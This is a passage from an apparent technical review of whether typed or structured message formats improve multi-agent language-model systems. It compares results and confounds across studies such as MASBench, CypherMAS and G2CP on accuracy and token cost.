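| Free debate among four | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, deliberation beat free debate by 0.95 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.41 to 1.54. Much of this lead comes from the ten software-design tasks, where debate averaged 5.78 and deliberation 8.13. On the other 30 non-routine tasks, the lead was about half a point. Deliberation also had phases, a shared workspace and a scoring procedure, and used 25 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the message types.

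A single agent scored 0.60 points higher than deliberation overall and used about 1/62 as many tokens. Deliberation did better only on tasks that require combining information from several perspectives. The reinsurance problem resembles those tasks, except that the single agent was given the full problem in them, whereas Pricing can't see the accounts.

Having a label for objections didn't lead to more objections in the final answers, either. The deliberating agents' answers contained an average of 3.8 objections and 4.3 risks, compared with 7.3 and 10.5 in the single agent's. But the deliberating agents almost always produced a minority report recording dissent, and none of the simpler systems did. Such a report could be useful to an auditor even when the decision is no better.

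### Taking the types away

To test the effect of typed messages, Prakash let the four agents write free text but kept the stages of deliberation. The average score was 8.32, compared with 8.24 for the full system. Taken at face value, the fourteen typed acts made no difference to quality.

However, the 8.32 without types comes from only 25 tasks, while the full system's 8.24 comes from all 45. Prakash lists running such tests in every task area as future work, which suggests that the 25 tasks left some areas out. If they left out the routine tasks, the 8.32 should be compared with the full system's average on the other 40 tasks, about 8.60. Removing the types would then have lowered the score by nearly 0.3 points.

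The test was also too small to detect an effect of that size. The scores without types had a spread of 1.47. If that is a standard deviation, the average of 25 scores is uncertain by about ±0.6 points. Prakash suggests that types may make results more consistent, because the spread was only 0.68 and 0.91 in the tests that removed other parts of the system. But the paper gives no spread for the full system, so it isn't clear that adding types would reduce the spread.

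Experiments with other teams have had mixed results. *CypherMAS* (2026), which measures how reliably agents route messages through a network, compared free text with a strict mode in which agents could communicate only through tool calls. Seven of the eleven models had a higher average success rate with free text, and four did better with strict messages. On a star-shaped network, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 48 percent of the time with free text and 1 percent with strict messages.

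Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, found the opposite with simpler labels. They gave two agents different parts of the evidence for a question and let them talk for up to ten turns. In one version the agents wrote freely, and in the other they marked each part of a message as a question, a response or a final answer. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one.

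| Model | Plain messages | Typed messages | Relative change in score | Change in message tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1 | 33.5 | +28.4% | −58% |
| GPT-5-nano | 43.4 | 49.7 | +14.5% | −73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50.9 | 55.5 | +9.1% | −45% |
| Qwen-Plus | 55.8 | 59.2 | +6.1% | −58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.4 | 55.2 | +1.5% | −71% |

The smallest model gained the most here, while in *CypherMAS* several of the weaker models did better with free text. The difficulty of producing each format may explain the difference. Writing a short tag around a question is easier than making a correct tool call, and a model that fails to produce the required format can't communicate at all.

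### Instructions to share information

In the typed version of their test, Chu and colleagues also gave the agents different instructions, telling them to think about what was still missing, ask about conflicting evidence and keep their messages short. The paper later describes the prompt as requiring a question in the first message and forbidding a final answer there, but the printed prompt contains no such rule.

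In one of their examples, the question was which of two invented authors, Elara Vance and Rhys Calder, had won more of certain awards. The first agent had evidence of three awards for Vance, and the second had evidence of four for Calder. With plain messages, the first agent saw no awards for Calder in its own documents and answered "Elara Vance" before the second agent had said anything. With typed messages, it asked about Calder's awards, learned of all four and answered correctly.

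The plain prompt had also told the agents to use their partner's information, so the clearer format may have helped. But a rule against answering in the first message would have prevented this mistake without any labels. To find out whether the format or the rule helped, the researchers would have to add that rule to the plain prompt.

### Phases and votes

In Chu and colleagues' scheduling task, typed messages came with even more changes. Five agents with private calendars had to find a 20-minute slot when all were free. Both versions compared here stored each agent's free times, the slots under discussion and the slots already rejected. The typed version also divided the discussion into phases, in which agents first named broad periods, then proposed exact slots and then voted on each with a 1 or a 0.

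| Model | Success with memory | Success with memory, types and phases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 40% | 63.5% |

These are the largest gains in the study, but the phases could account for much of them. The first phase directs all five agents to the same part of the week, and the voting phase makes every agent answer every proposal.

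In one run without types, four agents accepted a slot on the morning of day 4, and the fifth replied with only the day and time. The program tracking the talks didn't count this reply as a vote, and the run ended without a meeting although everyone was free. With the typed protocol, all five voted 1 for the same slot, and the software declared it the winner. A label for acceptance would probably have been enough to prevent the first run's failure. Dong's four types also lack such a label, so a reinsurance agent that replied with only "6 percent, 10 percent share" could cause the same confusion.

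### Precise content and automatic checks

A message format can also limit what agents say. *G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) tested such a format with agents that diagnose faults in a hydraulic press. The agents share a knowledge graph, a database in which links connect entries for parts, faults and repairs. In free text, one agent might ask for "the repair procedure" for a bearing failure and receive instructions for the wrong bearing. In G2CP, the agent names the exact entry, the kind of link to follow and how many links to follow. The table gives results for 500 synthetic questions.

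| System | Correct answers | Claims without support in the graph | Message tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71% | 14% | – |
| Team, free text | 67% | 23% | 2,847 |
| Team, named fields (JSON) | 74% | 18% | 2,134 |
| Team, exact graph operations (G2CP) | 90% | 2% | 768 |

The JSON messages have a field for the requested action, such as "diagnose", which works much like a label. Moving from free text to JSON raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and moving from JSON to exact operations raised it by another 16. The G2CP messages have seven types, including *request*, *inform* and *propose*. Ben Khaled and Monticolo tested the system with parts of the content removed, but never without the types. Accuracy fell from 90 to 82 percent without exact identifiers, and to 74 percent without a limit on how many links to follow.

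Besides its message format, G2CP has a fixed procedure for matching names in the question to entries in the knowledge graph and choosing which links to search. The printed prompts for the free-text agents contain nothing comparable, although Ben Khaled and Monticolo describe the message format as the only difference between the teams. On 21 real maintenance cases, G2CP gave the correct diagnosis in 18 and the free-text team in 11, so the format and procedure together seem useful where a good knowledge graph exists. Ben Khaled and Monticolo estimate that building one takes 200 to 500 hours.

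Chu and colleagues also used automatic checks in a game in which four to eight agents collect wood, sand and stone and carry them to warehouses. Code wrote the first line of each typed message, which gave the sender's position, load and goal. It also rejected messages with invented coordinates or quantities. Typing and checking messages this way raised scores by 1.1 to 4.2 points out of 100 across four models and two ways of choosing who receives a message. In the untyped version, letting an agent decide whether to write and to whom, instead of picking a teammate at random, raised scores by 2.4 to 6.6 points.

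Even an accurate message can mislead if the receiver trusts it for too long. In one run of the game, an agent carrying sand could see that its warehouse had no room for sand, but it trusted a teammate's earlier messages that there was room, tried to unload, and failed. A date on those messages might have prevented this, but the label "state report" would not have.

### Shorter messages and total cost

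Shorter messages don't explain why some models improved more than others in Chu and colleagues' question-answering task. DeepSeek-V3.2 shortened its messages by 71 percent and improved by only 1.5 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B shortened its messages by 58 percent and improved by 28.4 percent. Shorter messages may still have helped a little because they were easier to read.

The savings are also smaller than they look, because Chu and colleagues counted only the text that reached another agent. In the question-answering task, the plain version sent an agent's whole reply to its partner, while the typed version sent only a marked block, so a model could reason outside the block without that text being counted. For the game, they also counted everything the models wrote while preparing messages. The next table shows the effect of adding types when the agents choose whom to write to.

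| Model | Change in text sent | Change in all text written for messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −46% | −64% |
| Qwen-Plus | −39% | −17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −27% | −1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −20% | −3% |

For two of the four models, nearly all the apparent saving disappears. When the software picked the receiver at random, the same two models wrote 17 and 24 percent more text in total with typed messages, although they sent less. In the scheduling task, even the amount of text sent rose by more than half for GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2.

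*CypherMAS* found similarly mixed effects on the number of model calls. On a chain-shaped network, Qwen3.6-27B needed 549 calls with strict messages and 1,156 with free text, because wordy requests led to more confirmations. GLM-5.2 needed 1,248 calls with strict messages but only 573 with free text. A designer who wants to save money should therefore measure the total cost on the model the agents will use.

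Structured messages may help later, when a designer starts to improve the prompts. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) compared free text, loosely structured messages, and messages with fixed fields such as status, confidence and evidence. Automatic prompt optimisation raised performance by 4.3 points with fixed fields, 2.4 with loose structure, and less with free text. These fields describe a message's content rather than the act it performs, and a larger gain doesn't necessarily mean a better final result. Still, an agent that leaves a field empty is easier to correct than one that forgets to mention something in a paragraph.

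Most of these comparisons used small or older models. *CypherMAS* includes some of the newest, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but typed messages are still largely untested on the strongest models of late 2026. Those models should have less trouble with a strict format than Qwen3.5-9B did, but they should also misunderstand plain text less often, which leaves less for the labels to improve. A useful test would need tasks on which these models still fail, unlike the negotiations that two Llama models nearly always completed without any structure.
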